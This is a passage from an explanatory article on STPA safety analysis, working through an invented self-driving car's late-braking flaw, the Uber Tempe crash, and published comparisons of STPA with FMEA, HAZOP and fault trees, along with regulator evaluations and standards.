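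The invented car passes this check because it must brake when there is an obstacle and must not brake hard when there is none, and these are different contexts. But the brake controller cannot distinguish them for the first fraction of a second, which is why its designers added the wait. The check cannot reveal this problem because it compares states of the world. Thomas addresses it separately by requiring the process model to include every variable needed to choose a safe command.

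### Loss scenarios

The last step is to explain how each UCA could happen, and how a hazard could arise even though the controller gave the right command. Analysts work their way around the control loop. The aircraft examples below come from Leveson and Thomas:

| Class of cause | Airliner's automatic brakes | Invented car |
|---|---|---|
| The controller fails | The brake computer loses power | The brake controller's processor stops |
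| The algorithm is wrong | Slow processing delays the command after touchdown | The controller waits 0.6 s even when the car has less time than that |
| The process model is wrong | Wheel speed briefly reads zero during anti-skid braking, so the computer registers that the aircraft has stopped | The controller treats an old obstacle as new |
| Feedback is missing or late | Wheels slide on a wet runway without spinning fast enough, so no touchdown signal arrives | Glare hides the obstacle until the car is 15 m away |
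| The command is not carried out | An earlier command put the brakes into a backup mode that bypasses the computer | A leak leaves the brakes without pressure |

A controller can also pass on an unsafe command from another controller. The analyst should already have found that command while listing the other controller's UCAs. To cover security, the analyst asks whether an attacker could cause the same problem, for example by faking the wheel-speed signal.

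A list like this is not yet a set of scenarios. Leveson and Thomas say the most common mistake at this step is listing single factors. They object that this hides how factors combine and essentially turns the analysis back into an FMEA. In one of their examples, the brake computer treats the aircraft as still flying because it received no touchdown signal. They consider this scenario incomplete until it explains why the signal might be missing.

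For UCA-4, the analyst asks what could make the invented car brake late with nothing broken. One answer is that the obstacle's class changes at 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 seconds, as the car gets closer and the images improve:

| Time (s) | What happens | Age of current track (s) | Road left (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Perception detects the obstacle and opens a track | 0 | 40 |
| 0.5 | The class changes and perception opens a new track | 0 | 32.5 |
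| 1.0 | The class changes again | 0 | 25 |
| 1.42 | The last moment at which the car could brake and still stop in time | 0.42 | 18.75 |
| 1.5 | The class changes again | 0 | 17.5 |
| 2.1 | The track reaches the required age and the car brakes | 0.6 | 8.5 |
| 2.75 | The car hits the obstacle at about 11 m/s | – | 0 |

The car begins braking with 8.5 metres left, so it hits the obstacle at √(15² − 2 × 6 × 8.5), or about 11 m/s. Without the resets, it would have started braking at 0.6 seconds and stopped 12.25 metres short of the obstacle. Both components met their requirements. Perception detected the obstacle promptly and opened a new track for each new class, and the brake controller waited for a track 0.6 seconds old.

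The analyst can now write the scenario in full:

- **Scenario 1 for UCA-4:** An obstacle comes into view 40 m ahead of the car, which is travelling at 15 m/s. The brake controller gives the brake command too late [UCA-4] because it treats the obstacle as newly detected. It does so because it uses the age of the track to judge how long the obstacle has been there, while perception restarts that age whenever the obstacle's class changes. As a result, the car has too little road to stop [H-1].

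The two teams gave the same number different meanings, much like the airliner engineers with their "flaps extended" signal. The scenario suggests a more specific constraint:

- **C-4.1:** The time for which the brake controller waits must run from the first detection of an object, whatever happens to its class [Scenario 1].

Engineers could satisfy C-4.1 by having perception carry the age over to the new track, or by having the brake controller keep its own clock for each position on the road. Either way, they must check the change against UCA-2, because software that carries ages over too readily could join several brief false detections into one "old" object and brake unnecessarily.

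#### A real crash with a similar flaw

Uber's car in Tempe had a related problem. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road at night, away from any crosswalk, and the car's system first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. According to the NTSB, the software then switched repeatedly between classifying her as "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other". It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to consider people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her tracking history, so it predicted that she would either stay where she was or travel along the next lane. It did not recognise an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact.

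The system then held back braking for one second, a delay Uber had added out of concern about false alarms. After the delay, it was designed to brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision. Hard braking could no longer prevent it, so the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit her at 39 mph. The system had reported no sensor or system failures during the trip.

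Losing the history spoiled the prediction of her path, rather than restarting a timer as in the invented example. Uber's later fixes still resemble the constraints above. Its software now keeps an object's history when the class changes, as in C-4.1, and brakes to make a collision less severe even when it cannot prevent one, as SC-3 would require.

### What an FMEA would have recorded

An FMEA of the invented car, with a column for causes like the one in Thomas's sample worksheet, might contain these rows:

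| Part | Failure mode | Cause | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Does not detect the obstacle | Dirty camera, faulty radar | The car does not brake |
| Perception | Gives the obstacle the wrong class | Poor light, unusual shape | Minor: the car brakes for any class |
| Brake controller | Gives no brake command | Processor fault | The car does not brake |
| Brake controller | Brakes for a false detection | Waiting time set too short | Needless hard braking |

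The FMEA row for the wrong class comes closest to identifying the flaw. FMEA would allow a careful analyst to ask what happens after the software corrects the class, learn that it opens a new track, look up what the brake controller does with new tracks, and find the problem.

But the method gives the analyst little reason to do it. The perception software is supposed to open a new track, so doing so is not a failure mode, and the 0.6-second rule is in another component's requirements. In FMEA, the analyst also considers one failure at a time, and a single class change is harmless here. If the class changes only once, at 0.5 seconds, the car brakes at 1.1 seconds and stops with 4.75 metres to spare. If it changes again at 1.0 seconds, the car hits the obstacle at 5.7 m/s. An analyst who worked through a single misclassification and its timing would correctly conclude that the car stops.

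Someone using another older technique might well do better. A HAZOP team could apply the guide word "late" to the brake command, and a fault tree could start from "car brakes too late". *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe*, a mailing-list post by PBL (presumably Peter Bernard Ladkin), comments that a hazard-identification process would surely have recognised that Uber's object categories were inappropriate. That seems right for the missing category of pedestrians away from a crossing, since anyone listing vulnerable road users would think of them. The discarded history is harder to find, because the analyst has to know how the software handles a change of class.

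An STPA analyst has to know that too, just as an analyst studying Mars Polar Lander would have needed to know about the false signals from its legs. An analysis done before engineers have settled those details can produce C-4 but not C-4.1. The team has to return to the scenarios once the tracking rules exist, or it will miss the flaw as well.

### From loss to test case

Analysts add links as they work, so a finished STPA already contains a trace from each loss down to the design. Engineers can extend it to the tests:

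| Item | Content | Linked to |
|---|---|---|
| L-1 | Death or injury | – |
| H-1 | The car has less road than it needs to stop before an obstacle | L-1, L-2 |
| SC-1 | The car must have enough road to stop before any obstacle | H-1 |
| UCA-4 | The brake controller gives the brake command too late | H-1 |
| C-4 | The brake controller must give the command within 1.42 s in the stated conditions | UCA-4 |
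| Scenario 1 | Class changes restart the track's age | UCA-4 |
| C-4.1 | The wait must run from first detection | Scenario 1 |
| Test 1 | Obstacle at 40 m, car at 15 m/s, class changes at 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 s; the car must brake within 1.42 s and stop short | C-4, C-4.1 |

Engineers working from C-4 alone might have tested an obstacle that keeps its class, and the flawed car would have passed. It would also have passed any test with a single change of class. If the change comes after 0.6 seconds, the car is already braking, and if it comes earlier, the car still brakes by 1.2 seconds. To expose the flaw at this speed and distance, a test needs at least two changes, with no track lasting 0.6 seconds before the next change and the last change coming after 0.82 seconds. Engineers would probably not choose that combination without the scenario.

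Some researchers have automated part of this work. *A Systematic and Semi-Automatic Safety-Based Test Case Generation Approach* (2016) derives test cases from the results of an STPA. *A comprehensive safety engineering approach for software-intensive systems based on STPA* (2016) describes using those results to build a model of the controller's safe behaviour, then running it through a model checker, a program that searches a model for ways to violate a stated property. Each violation is a sequence of steps that can serve as a test. This could save a lot of labour, but if the model of the invented car left out changes of class, the tests would leave them out too.

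Engineers can also use the trace when they change the system. Suppose the company wants to raise the invented car's speed to 20 m/s. An engineer follows the links from H-1 to C-4 and recalculates the limit. The car now needs 33.3 metres to stop, so it must start braking within 0.33 seconds of an obstacle coming into view at 40 metres. The controller waits 0.6 seconds, so the car would hit the obstacle at 8 m/s even if the obstacle's class never changed.

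## Comparisons of STPA with older methods on the same system

In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas write that researchers have many times applied both STPA and an older method to the same system. The older methods were fault trees, HAZOP and a form of FMEA that also ranks failures by severity. In every comparison, they say, STPA found all the causal scenarios that the older method did, and many more. The additional scenarios often involved software, or accidents in which nothing failed.

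Several kinds of study support the claim that STPA adds something to the older methods. Few researchers have tested the claim that it leaves out nothing those methods find, and the comparison that reports both methods' results most fully contradicts it.

### Redoing a published analysis

The easiest way to compare STPA with an older method is to repeat a published analysis using STPA. Fleming and Wilkinson, from MIT and Honeywell, did this for aircraft wheel brakes in 2014. They concluded that the standard process did not integrate human factors, left gaps in identifying unsafe software behaviour and relied in practice on incorrect probabilities. Thomas and Van Houdt (2024) summarise these findings in *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety*, a report for the FAA.

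On the mailing list where Ladkin discussed MIT's work on the brakes, Matthew Squair pointed out that MIT had compared STPA only with the worked example in ARP4761. SAE published that example to teach a process, so it may not have been anyone's best attempt at a complete analysis. Bozzano and colleagues also improved on it with automated checks, without using STPA. Ladkin considers redoing a worked example a standard way to compare methods, but he is wary of generalising from the result.

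Comparisons are more informative when they redo an analysis that engineers relied on. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) describes two such studies. Ishimatsu and colleagues compared an STPA of the H-II Transfer Vehicle, an unmanned craft that supplies the International Space Station, with the fault trees used to certify it. They concluded that the STPA contained every cause in the fault trees, plus others in the software, the system design and the way the parts were integrated. Fleming and colleagues analysed a procedure that lets aircraft change altitude over oceans where the usual separation rules would prevent it. They listed 19 safety requirements that were in neither of the two official analysis documents.

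This result is hard to dismiss because readers can check the 19 requirements against the two documents. It may not all be due to STPA, though, since a new team often notices something new whatever method it uses. To separate the effect of the method from the effect of a new team, researchers would also need another team to repeat the older analysis.

Sulaman and colleagues also noticed that the people comparing STPA with methods like FMEA had presented STPA themselves or helped to develop it, so they ran their own comparison.

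### FMEA and STPA on a collision avoidance system

Their system uses a radar and a camera to detect obstacles in front of a car. It estimates the probability of a collision and warns the driver. If the driver does not respond, it brakes and reduces the engine's torque. Sulaman had published an STPA of this system in 2014. Beer then did an FMEA using the same descriptions, without looking at Sulaman's results. They roughly estimated that both analyses took about the same time. Sulaman matched the two lists of hazards, Beer checked the matches and added one, and their two co-authors reviewed the work.

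The FMEA identified 21 hazards and the STPA 22. Together they came to 30 different hazards, and Sulaman and colleagues write that both methods identified 13 of them, STPA alone nine and FMEA alone eight. Their row-by-row list gives different figures: 11 shared, 11 from STPA alone and eight from FMEA alone. The discrepancy arises because two of the STPA's entries each match two entries in the FMEA, so 11 entries on one side correspond to 13 on the other. Their percentages for each type of hazard fit the row-by-row list, and convert to these counts:

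| Type of hazard | STPA only (11) | FMEA only (8) | Both (11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction between components | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Software error | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| Human error | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Component failure | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| System error | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The columns add up to more than their totals because some hazards have more than one type.

The first row gives Leveson's argument some support. Sulaman's STPA included every interaction hazard that the FMEA did, plus two more. But the FMEA still included three interaction hazards and 13 software hazards, which is more than would be expected from a method restricted to broken parts. Beer used a version of FMEA adapted for software, in which incorrect behaviour counts as a failure. The STPA described causes in more detail, especially delayed or missing communication. Sulaman and colleagues conclude that the two methods found similar types of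 hazard and complemented each other.

The eight hazards missing from the STPA included a serious one, a failure to hand over from automatic to manual braking. In an FMEA, analysts can rank risks by multiplying scores for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. Beer gave this failure 5 × 4 × 4, or 80, and no hazard in his analysis scored higher. The STPA did list a broken connection between the brake pedal and the brake actuator as a cause of a different hazard, so on a generous reading it came close to identifying the handover failure. Another missing hazard was an attacker impersonating a measuring device, which Beer scored at only 15 because he thought it very unlikely.

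The 11 hazards that only the STPA contained were mostly serious too. Sulaman rated seven catastrophic, three moderate and one negligible. However, the three moderate ones all describe the car braking unnecessarily, each because of a different false signal or malfunction. Two of the catastrophic ones describe the engine's torque staying too high because of different missing signals. An analyst who counted outcomes instead of signals would have a shorter list but know just as much about the car. In the handbook's terms, most of these entries are closer to unsafe control actions or their causes than to hazards.

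A defender of STPA could object that the STPA analysis was not done very well. Sulaman had five years of research experience in safety, while Beer had twenty years in industry. The analysis identified no human errors, although the system warns the driver and cancels its own braking if the driver takes over. Sulaman and colleagues suggest that this is because people have little to do in the system. An experienced STPA analyst would probably still have asked what a driver might do while wrongly expecting the car to brake.

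It is also impossible to tell how much of the difference came from the methods and how much from the two men. Sulaman and colleagues acknowledge that analysts who start with the same information often get different results. Two people who both used FMEA might have produced lists that differed just as much.

The overlap allows a rough estimate of how many hazards both analyses missed. The FMEA covered 11 of the STPA's 22 hazards, or half. Its own list has 19 hazards once the double matches are merged. If those 19 are also half of all the hazards in the system, there were about 38 in total. The two analyses found 30 between them, so both missed about eight. This assumes that a hazard one analyst noticed was no easier for the other to notice. Some hazards are probably obvious to everyone, in which case the true number missed is higher.

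Using more analysts helps separate the effect of the method from the skill of the person using it, because one unusually good or careless analyst has less influence on the result. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2016) had 21 bachelor's and master's students apply fault trees, FMEA and STPA to a train door controller, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision avoidance system. They measured how effectively and efficiently the students identified software safety requirements, and how easy each technique was to understand and use. Because students have few habits to unlearn and little experience of real systems, the results are much better evidence of how well beginners use each method than of how well professionals do.

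### Tests against real incidents

Counts like these weight every hazard equally, and nobody knows which hazards would have hurt anyone. Some researchers have therefore used systems that had an accident or a near miss. They ask teams who know nothing about the incident to analyse the design, then check whether each team identified the flaw that led to the incident.

In 2020 Thomas reported a test in which separate teams of experienced professionals applied STPA, fault trees and FMEA to a cooling system with automated and human controls. According to Thomas and Van Houdt, only STPA revealed the critical design flaws that had led to catastrophic events in service. These included automation that was unsafe in certain conditions, undocumented assumptions about the operators and the surroundings, and faulty procedures.

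This is a good design because the answer came from what had actually happened, and none of the teams knew it. But Thomas and Van Houdt don't say how many teams or flaws there were, or who decided whether a team's wording matched what had happened. An entry such as "operator misunderstands the automation" could match many different accidents.

Leveson considers Jamal and colleagues' (2022) study of a fertiliser plant the most scientific comparison of STPA with HAZOP. John Thomas appears to be one of its authors. The study covers the part of the plant that removes carbon dioxide. Before the plant opened, a HAZOP team analysed this part and produced 436 actions, which independent reviewers then checked for gaps. The team missed that a valve supplying seal gas needed to close whenever the methanator, one of the plant's reactors, shut down automatically. This omission later contributed to a hydrogen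 fire.

An STPA team then analysed the same system, using only information from before it went into service and without knowing about the fire. The team identified the fire's causes and recommended the corrections that the plant had adopted afterwards. Leveson reports that this team was less than half the size of the HAZOP team, had less than half the time, and knew the plant less well, though its members could ask questions. Both teams included people with more than ten years' experience of their method.

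The result is impressive, but the researchers chose a plant whose HAZOP had already missed something, which biases the comparison against HAZOP. Suppose two methods each catch eight flaws in ten, with chance deciding which. If a researcher looks only at flaws the first method missed, the first will score zero and the second will score eight in ten. The fertiliser study has this problem because it used the plant's own HAZOP. The cooling test has it to a lesser degree, because new teams did the FMEA and the fault trees. But if the original designers had used those techniques, the remaining flaws would tend to be ones the techniques are bad at finding.

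This bias cannot explain how the STPA team found the flaw in the valve. A very long list of recommendations could explain it, because such a list would be likely to include almost anything. Readers cannot check how long the list was, because Leveson gives the number of actions from the HAZOP but not from the STPA. However, the STPA team was smaller and worked for less time, which makes a very long list less likely.

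#### The engine controls

The case closest to a real prediction concerns engine controls at Rolls-Royce. In 2014 Fletcher described using STPA on a system meant to protect an airliner against malfunctioning thrust control. The system had already been designed, analysed by the standard process, independently reviewed and flown for two years. STPA identified a single cause that could defeat several protections at once, with catastrophic results, and 30 other causes of unsafe behaviour.

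The company made several late changes to the design, which had already flown for two years. Such changes are expensive, so its engineers must have taken at least some of the findings seriously. The design needed changes to meet the existing rule about single failures, so the older process had missed a problem it was specifically supposed to catch. That is stronger evidence against the older process than a longer list of hazards would be.

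Meanwhile, control systems with the same intended functions, from other manufacturers or for other aircraft, went through the standard process without STPA. The FAA approved them, partly because it had concluded that they would respond correctly to certain discrepancies. One of these systems later shut down both engines of an aircraft unexpectedly. Nobody died, and no recommendations followed. A second double shutdown led to a safety bulletin, new procedures, new requirements and a software change. Thomas and Van Houdt write that both events happened "in exactly the way STPA predicted" and that the changes matched those from the earlier STPA.

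The STPA was done before the shutdowns, so hindsight could have influenced only how its findings were matched to them. The shutdowns happened in different systems from the one Fletcher analysed, and Thomas set out the match in a 2023 talk, after both events. To establish how exact the prediction was, an independent engineer would need to compare the original STPA with the investigation of each shutdown. It would also help to know how many of the 30 other causes had counterparts in the later systems but never led to anything.

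There is some evidence that the original finding did not depend on one gifted analyst. INTA, presumably the Spanish aerospace institute, and others later gave the same control system to people with standard STPA training. Thomas and Van Houdt report that these people consistently identified the flaws, including the catastrophic one, while teams using the standard processes missed them.

### Unmanned aircraft and the missing denominator

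The largest numerical difference between the methods comes from a 2017 study by K. Johnson, of MIT and the US Air Force. Two separate expert teams analysed an unmanned aircraft with software for detecting and avoiding other traffic. One used STPA and the other used functional hazard analysis (FHA), the function-by-function review that begins civil aviation's safety process. Johnson looked only at unsafe coordination, where several controllers share a task and their decisions conflict or leave a gap.

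Johnson divided such problems into nine categories. In Thomas and Van Houdt's summary, the FHA covered none of the scenarios in five categories, which held about 45% of all the known scenarios. In the other four, it missed 55% of the scenarios that the STPA had identified. The summary doesn't combine these figures, but the calculation is short:

- The other four categories hold 100% − 45% = 55% of the scenarios.
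- The FHA covered 100% − 55% = 45% of those.
- Its total coverage was therefore 0.55 × 0.45 ≈ 0.25, or about a quarter.

Johnson measured the FHA against the list that the STPA produced. STPA therefore scores 100% automatically, and the calculation would leave out anything that only the FHA team noticed. The figure means that the FHA contained about a quarter of what the STPA contained. It doesn't measure what share of the real hazards either team found.

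The comparison's choice of subject also favours STPA. The title of Johnson's talk, *Extending Systems-Theoretic Safety Analyses for Coordination*, suggests that the STPA team used a version of the method built to find coordination problems. FHA is only a first stage, so engineers might catch some conflicts between controllers later, in a fault tree or a flight test. The percentages also don't distinguish a scenario that destroys the aircraft from one that wastes a little fuel.

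Even so, a difference this large probably isn't all an artefact. Bell, the helicopter manufacturer, had a similar experience when it used STPA alongside the standard civil and military processes on a future aircraft that could fly with or without a crew. Its engineers planned to add the new findings to their existing analyses. According to a 2022 talk by Mutuel, they could not express some complex unsafe behaviours in an FHA even after STPA had identified them, so a more careful FHA team would not have solved the problem.

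### Who compares the methods

Much of this evidence comes from a small group of people. Thomas co-wrote the handbook, ran the cooling test, presented the follow-up to the engine case, and wrote the FAA report that summarises both. Van Houdt, his co-author on that report, was one of its sponsors at the FAA. These ties could bias the results, because the people testing the method also choose the system, train the analysts and decide what counts as a match, and even an honest person can favour a method they believe in when making these choices. The ties don't make the findings false, and people who know a method well are the natural people to test it.

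Thomas and Van Houdt describe their table of industrial experience as a selection of 60 public, peer-reviewed evaluations and uses of STPA. Nearly all the works they cite for it are talks at the STAMP/STPA workshops, which exist for people interested in the method. Engineers who tried STPA, found nothing new and went back to fault trees have little reason to present their experience there. The table includes complaints about training and reluctant managers, but no case in which STPA did worse than an older method.

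Some of the talks describe useful trials. Embraer's engineers analysed an aircraft's smoke control system with STPA in parallel with the standard methods, so STPA did not have the advantage of going second. They reported that STPA found additional accident scenarios involving interactions between components, as well as hidden assumptions about how people would behave. At Boeing, engineers used STPA on software that moves an aircraft's control surfaces automatically during flight tests. The system had already been used in similar tests, but the analysis still led to new requirements, procedures and software changes. Team members said nobody would have caught these problems without STPA, but the trial could not test this.

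The claims about time and cost are less consistent. L3Harris, a defence company, reported finding relevant hazards six times faster with STPA. The fertiliser team using STPA needed less than half the time of the team using HAZOP. Sulaman and Beer took about the same amount of time as each other. These figures measure different things, since a faster rate of finding hazards could just mean that analysts split them into smaller entries. Leveson writes that comparisons in other industries have found STPA cheaper, particularly once people have training and experience, but that nobody has yet properly compared it with HAZOP.

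The team's experience affects the results as well as the cost. Leveson complains that in published comparisons with HAZOP, the HAZOP teams are usually experts while the STPA teams are often inexperienced, and that the systems are often very simple. Thomas and Van Houdt say an STPA team typically needs a qualified facilitator, a role that usually takes years of experience leading large projects. These points about experience are reasonable, but together they make a bad result easy to explain away, since a critic can usually find some way in which the team was underqualified. Ladkin describes companies doing the same with FMEA, responding to evidence against it by insisting that their own engineers do it properly. For a fair comparison, researchers would have to agree on who is qualified before anyone sees the results.

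Sources also differ in how confidently they describe the evidence. In slides, AVIATE (2024), a project at the University of Illinois, says that "controlled studies" show STPA finds more causal scenarios. Two years later, Leveson says that scientific comparisons are only beginning in the process industry, and she asks for more, including studies of the performance of trained analysts.

### What STPA missed

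The handbook's stronger claim, that STPA finds everything the older methods do, needs a count that most of these studies do not provide:

| System | Older method | Hazards or causes found only by the older method |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer Vehicle spacecraft | Fault trees | None, according to the researchers |
| Car collision avoidance | FMEA | 8 of 30 |
| Cooling system | Fault trees, FMEA | Not reported |
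| Fertiliser plant | HAZOP | Not reported |
| Engine controls | Standard aviation process | Not reported |
| Unmanned aircraft | FHA | Not reported |

For the fertiliser plant, Leveson lists eleven kinds of weakness that the HAZOP did not adequately consider, such as missing feedback and conflicting commands from different controllers. She says both methods found physical problems such as a blocked valve, but does not say whether all 436 HAZOP actions had a counterpart in the STPA. Some probably did not, because the STPA team was smaller and knew the plant less well.

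Sulaman and Beer's paper appeared online in December 2017, shortly before the handbook. It counted hazards, whereas Leveson and Thomas were writing about causal scenarios in particular evaluations, so it does not strictly refute them. But it shows that an analyst can follow STPA's steps and still miss serious hazards that appear in an FMEA. Jackson's Alloy analysis of one of Leveson's own examples suggests that inexperience is not the only reason this happens.

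Researchers could test the handbook's claim better by reversing the incident studies. They would collect systems whose designers had used STPA from the start, wait for incidents, and ask new teams to look for the flaws behind them with a HAZOP or a fault tree. The choice of cases would then favor the older methods instead of STPA. If the new teams rarely found what the STPA had missed, the claim would be much easier to believe.

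## What regulators who tried STPA concluded, and the dispute over probabilities

Aviation regulators have to assess STPA without waiting for an experiment like that, because a manufacturer may already offer them an STPA as evidence that an aircraft is safe. The FAA sponsored a project in which about 20 specialists learned STPA, tried it on real systems and answered a survey about it. They came from the FAA, NASA, the European Union's aviation agency (EASA), Brazil's (ANAC) and the UN's civil aviation body (ICAO). Thomas and Van Houdt's report on the project is dated July 2024, and the FAA released a slightly corrected version in May 2025.

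More than 80 percent of the participants had worked in aircraft certification and safety assessment, so they knew the older methods well. Early participants chose the survey questions before anyone reviewed STPA, which made it harder to tailor the questions to the method's strengths. The participants then took a short class and applied STPA to systems that had already passed the standard process. According to the slides *Regulator Evaluations of STPA in Aviation* (2025), another team collected records of what had gone wrong with those systems in service, which the participants saw only after finishing their analyses.

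Thomas and Van Houdt report that the participants found real flaws that independent teams using existing methods had overlooked. On every survey question, more than two-thirds of those who answered agreed. All the participants said STPA was a stronger way to identify assumptions about automation and human behaviour, and that it added something to current practice. They recommended including it in safety assessments.

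The participants were less united about the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor. Most participants believed STPA would catch the MAX's problems with automation and human factors more reliably than current practice, though Thomas and Van Houdt leave out the word "most" when they repeat this finding in the body of the report. Some participants missed part of the MAX discussions, which ran over time, but the survey still included the question for everyone. Participants also already knew why the aircraft had crashed, so their answers are weak evidence of what an STPA team would have found beforehand.

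About 70 other FAA staff had evaluated STPA earlier, in three of the classes the agency has run since 2017. The largest, with about 30 people, took place in Seattle after the MAX crashes. Staff in all three classes reported that the FAA would benefit from STPA. A few comments were more doubtful, including one that a regulator would not use the method directly on a project, although general knowledge of it was helpful.

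### How much the survey shows

Regulators have less reason than a method's inventors to favour it, so their approval is useful evidence. But nobody asked the agencies for an official position, and the report states that it is not FAA policy. The participants were those who were available and able to take part, and sceptics were probably less likely to make time. Some did not answer every question, so if only eleven of the roughly 20 participants answered one, eight in favour would have met the two-thirds mark. One question asked whether safety assessments "should or will" include STPA, so a participant who thought its adoption was inevitable but unwise could have said yes.

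The survey also had no comparison group. Similar specialists given the same amount of training in HAZOP might also have found overlooked flaws and been just as enthusiastic.

The flaws participants found are better evidence than their opinions, but Thomas and Van Houdt don't say how many flaws there were or how many participants found them. The project's slides include a control structure for an engine with protection against thrust malfunctions, much like the Rolls-Royce system whose flaws Thomas had already presented. If the participants analysed that system, their instructors may have known about the flaws even though the participants did not. The projects were also small, and nobody attempted a full certification.

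Several participants said their own rules give manufacturers little reason to tell a regulator what a new method has found. A company that reports an extra hazard may face a longer certification, while a competitor that used only the older methods does not have to discuss it. Regulators therefore see few STPAs, and they are slow to write guidance that would encourage companies to submit more because they have little experience of the method.

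One participant suggested that STPA could save money. Aviation developers build software to a *development assurance level*, from A for the most critical functions down to E. The participant thought that a system built mostly to level C, with monitors built to level A, could be better than one built to level A throughout, if specialists from several fields analyzed it extensively with STPA. Safety would then depend on the STPA missing very little.

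### The people needed to do it and to check it

Thomas and Van Houdt warn that teams will have limited success with STPA unless they have training, practice on real projects and, typically, an experienced facilitator. They add that years of general familiarity don't make someone an expert. People proficient in another method often say changing their mindset was the hardest part. Future facilitators learn best on large, successful projects, but those projects already need a facilitator, so the supply can only grow slowly.

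BAE, a British defence company, reported that STPA did not require extensive training, while L3Harris found effective training difficult without expert instructors. In *Quality Control for Real-World STPA*, Thomas and Young (2026) describe auditing a government-funded STPA of an important information system. The team that did the analysis was very talented, but the results did not meet the sponsor's expectations.

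A regulator needs some of the same skill, because an STPA of the hypothetical car could include every link and still omit the scenario that exposes the tracking flaw.

Thomas and Van Houdt say the FAA isn't yet ready to do better than that. Its staff don't have enough experience using STPA to meet regulatory objectives. It has no guidance for companies preparing an STPA-based submission, and its internal criteria for reviewing one are not specific enough. It also lacks adequate criteria for judging whether analysts at a manufacturer and its suppliers are qualified. Thomas and Van Houdt suggest training a few in-house facilitators. FAA staff recommended that a joint team from the agency and industry apply STPA to a suitable project, then judge the results against the FAA's regulatory objectives.

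### Recognition in standards

Standards bodies have moved faster than the FAA. SAE International issued a recommended practice for STPA in cars in February 2022 and extended it to any industry with *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Recommended Practices for Evaluations of Safety-Critical Systems* (2023). In March 2025 it published a full standard, J3307, titled *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Standard for All Industries*. The standard defines the terms, the steps and what a team must deliver, and companies may use it to satisfy a contract or a regulation. According to MIT STAMP Workshop's *The First Cross-Industry STPA Standard* (2025), teams must document the results of every sub-step. Auditors can check those records, but the standard doesn't oblige any regulator to accept the analysis.

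Other documents mention STPA as one method among several or apply it to a particular field. *STPA in Industry Standards and Processes* (2024) lists these:

| Document | Field |
|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 21448 | Cars: hazards that arise when a function works as intended |
| RTCA DO-356A | Aircraft: cybersecurity |
| IEC 63187 | Defence: safety-critical electronic systems |
| Two reports from EPRI, an electric power research institute | Nuclear power: digital controls |

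Civil aircraft safety is the conspicuous gap in the acceptance of STPA. A draft SAE report, AIR6913, explains how to use STPA alongside ARP4761 and ARP4754, and the committee that writes those two guides voted on the draft. *A New STPA Standard for Aircraft Safety Assessment and Development Assurance* (Thomas, 2025) reports that 80 of the committee's 114 voting members cast a vote, with 48 in favour and 32 against. The draft failed because it needed 75 percent approval, or 60 votes.

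This vote is a useful check on the survey, because committee members did not have to take an STPA course before voting. Most voters still approved, though by a smaller margin. The 32 opponents may not have rejected STPA itself, since all of them proposed wording they would accept. By March 2025, members were meeting monthly to work through the comments.

STPA has had more success in aircraft security. Thomas and Van Houdt report that the Brazilian manufacturer Embraer proposed it as an alternative way to comply with a security standard, and that the proposal was accepted. Aircraft safety rules call for numbers, but attackers have no established failure rate, so security may be an easier place to start.

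### The missing probability

The rules limit how probable a catastrophic failure may be, but STPA identifies unsafe control actions and scenarios without assigning them probabilities. Nanda, Jahagirdar and Erabhovi (2026), in *An Integrated Model-Based Safety Analysis of Stall Warning and Protection Systems*, consider this a drawback and say STPA needs translating to fit numerical regulations. They analysed a system that warns of an approaching stall and pushes the nose down if the pilots don't respond. Using a functional hazard analysis, they identified eight failure conditions, and using fault trees, 12 minimal combinations of failures. With STPA they identified 31 unsafe control actions, nine of which were missing from the other two analyses.

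They recommend using all three methods. The functional analysis ranks severity, the fault trees supply probabilities, and STPA supplies requirements for the software. This fits current civil aviation rules fairly well, because those rules don't require a failure rate for software errors either. Instead, they set an assurance level based on the severity of what could go wrong, and that level determines how rigorously developers must work.

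A combined process satisfies the certification rule, but engineers also need probabilities to make choices. STPA shows that shortening the invented car's 0.6-second wait would cause more needless braking and that lengthening it would cause more late braking. But to choose the best wait, engineers have to know how often false detections last that long and how often real obstacles appear at close range. Managers also need probabilities when they can afford only some of the proposed fixes or have to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

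Leveson replies that software does not fail at random. A fault tree needs a probability for each event at its base, but a mistaken requirement has no failure rate, so an analyst must leave it out or make up a number. Either choice can make a dangerous system look safe.

One objection is that even if software always behaves the same way in the same situation, the situations themselves arrive more or less at random. Once engineers knew about the invented car's tracking flaw, they could search recorded drives for obstacles that changed class twice at the wrong moments, and estimate how often the flaw would cause a crash. Leveson could fairly answer that engineers who knew about the flaw would just fix it, and that nobody can count undiscovered flaws. That answer is convincing for the tracking flaw but not for the length of the wait, where every setting leaves some risk and someone still has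 to choose one.

### The evidence on risk matrices

Engineers who lack exact probabilities often use a risk matrix, a table with likelihood categories down the side and severity categories across the top. Each cell gives a rating, such as "high" or "medium". Leveson (2019) argues in *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA* that the likelihood ratings are usually poor, drawing on STPA projects that she and her colleagues compared with official risk assessments.

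The official assessment of an upgraded Black Hawk helicopter rated the loss of displayed flight information as catastrophic but improbable, because the displays had backup hardware and the developers had written the software rigorously. But backup hardware doesn't help if it runs the same flawed design, and developers can rigorously implement a wrong requirement. The assessment also considered failures one at a time, although a crew might cope with losing its altitude reading or with poor visibility but not with both. The STPA found realistic scenarios for every failure that the official assessment had dismissed as improbable.

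The other was a naval vessel with computer-controlled positioning. Its owners ignored the STPA and put the vessel into service, and within two months it collided with a nuclear submarine. Leveson writes that the accident "sounds like" a scenario in the STPA. She calls her evidence anecdotal and says she knows of no scientific test of how accurate risk matrices are.

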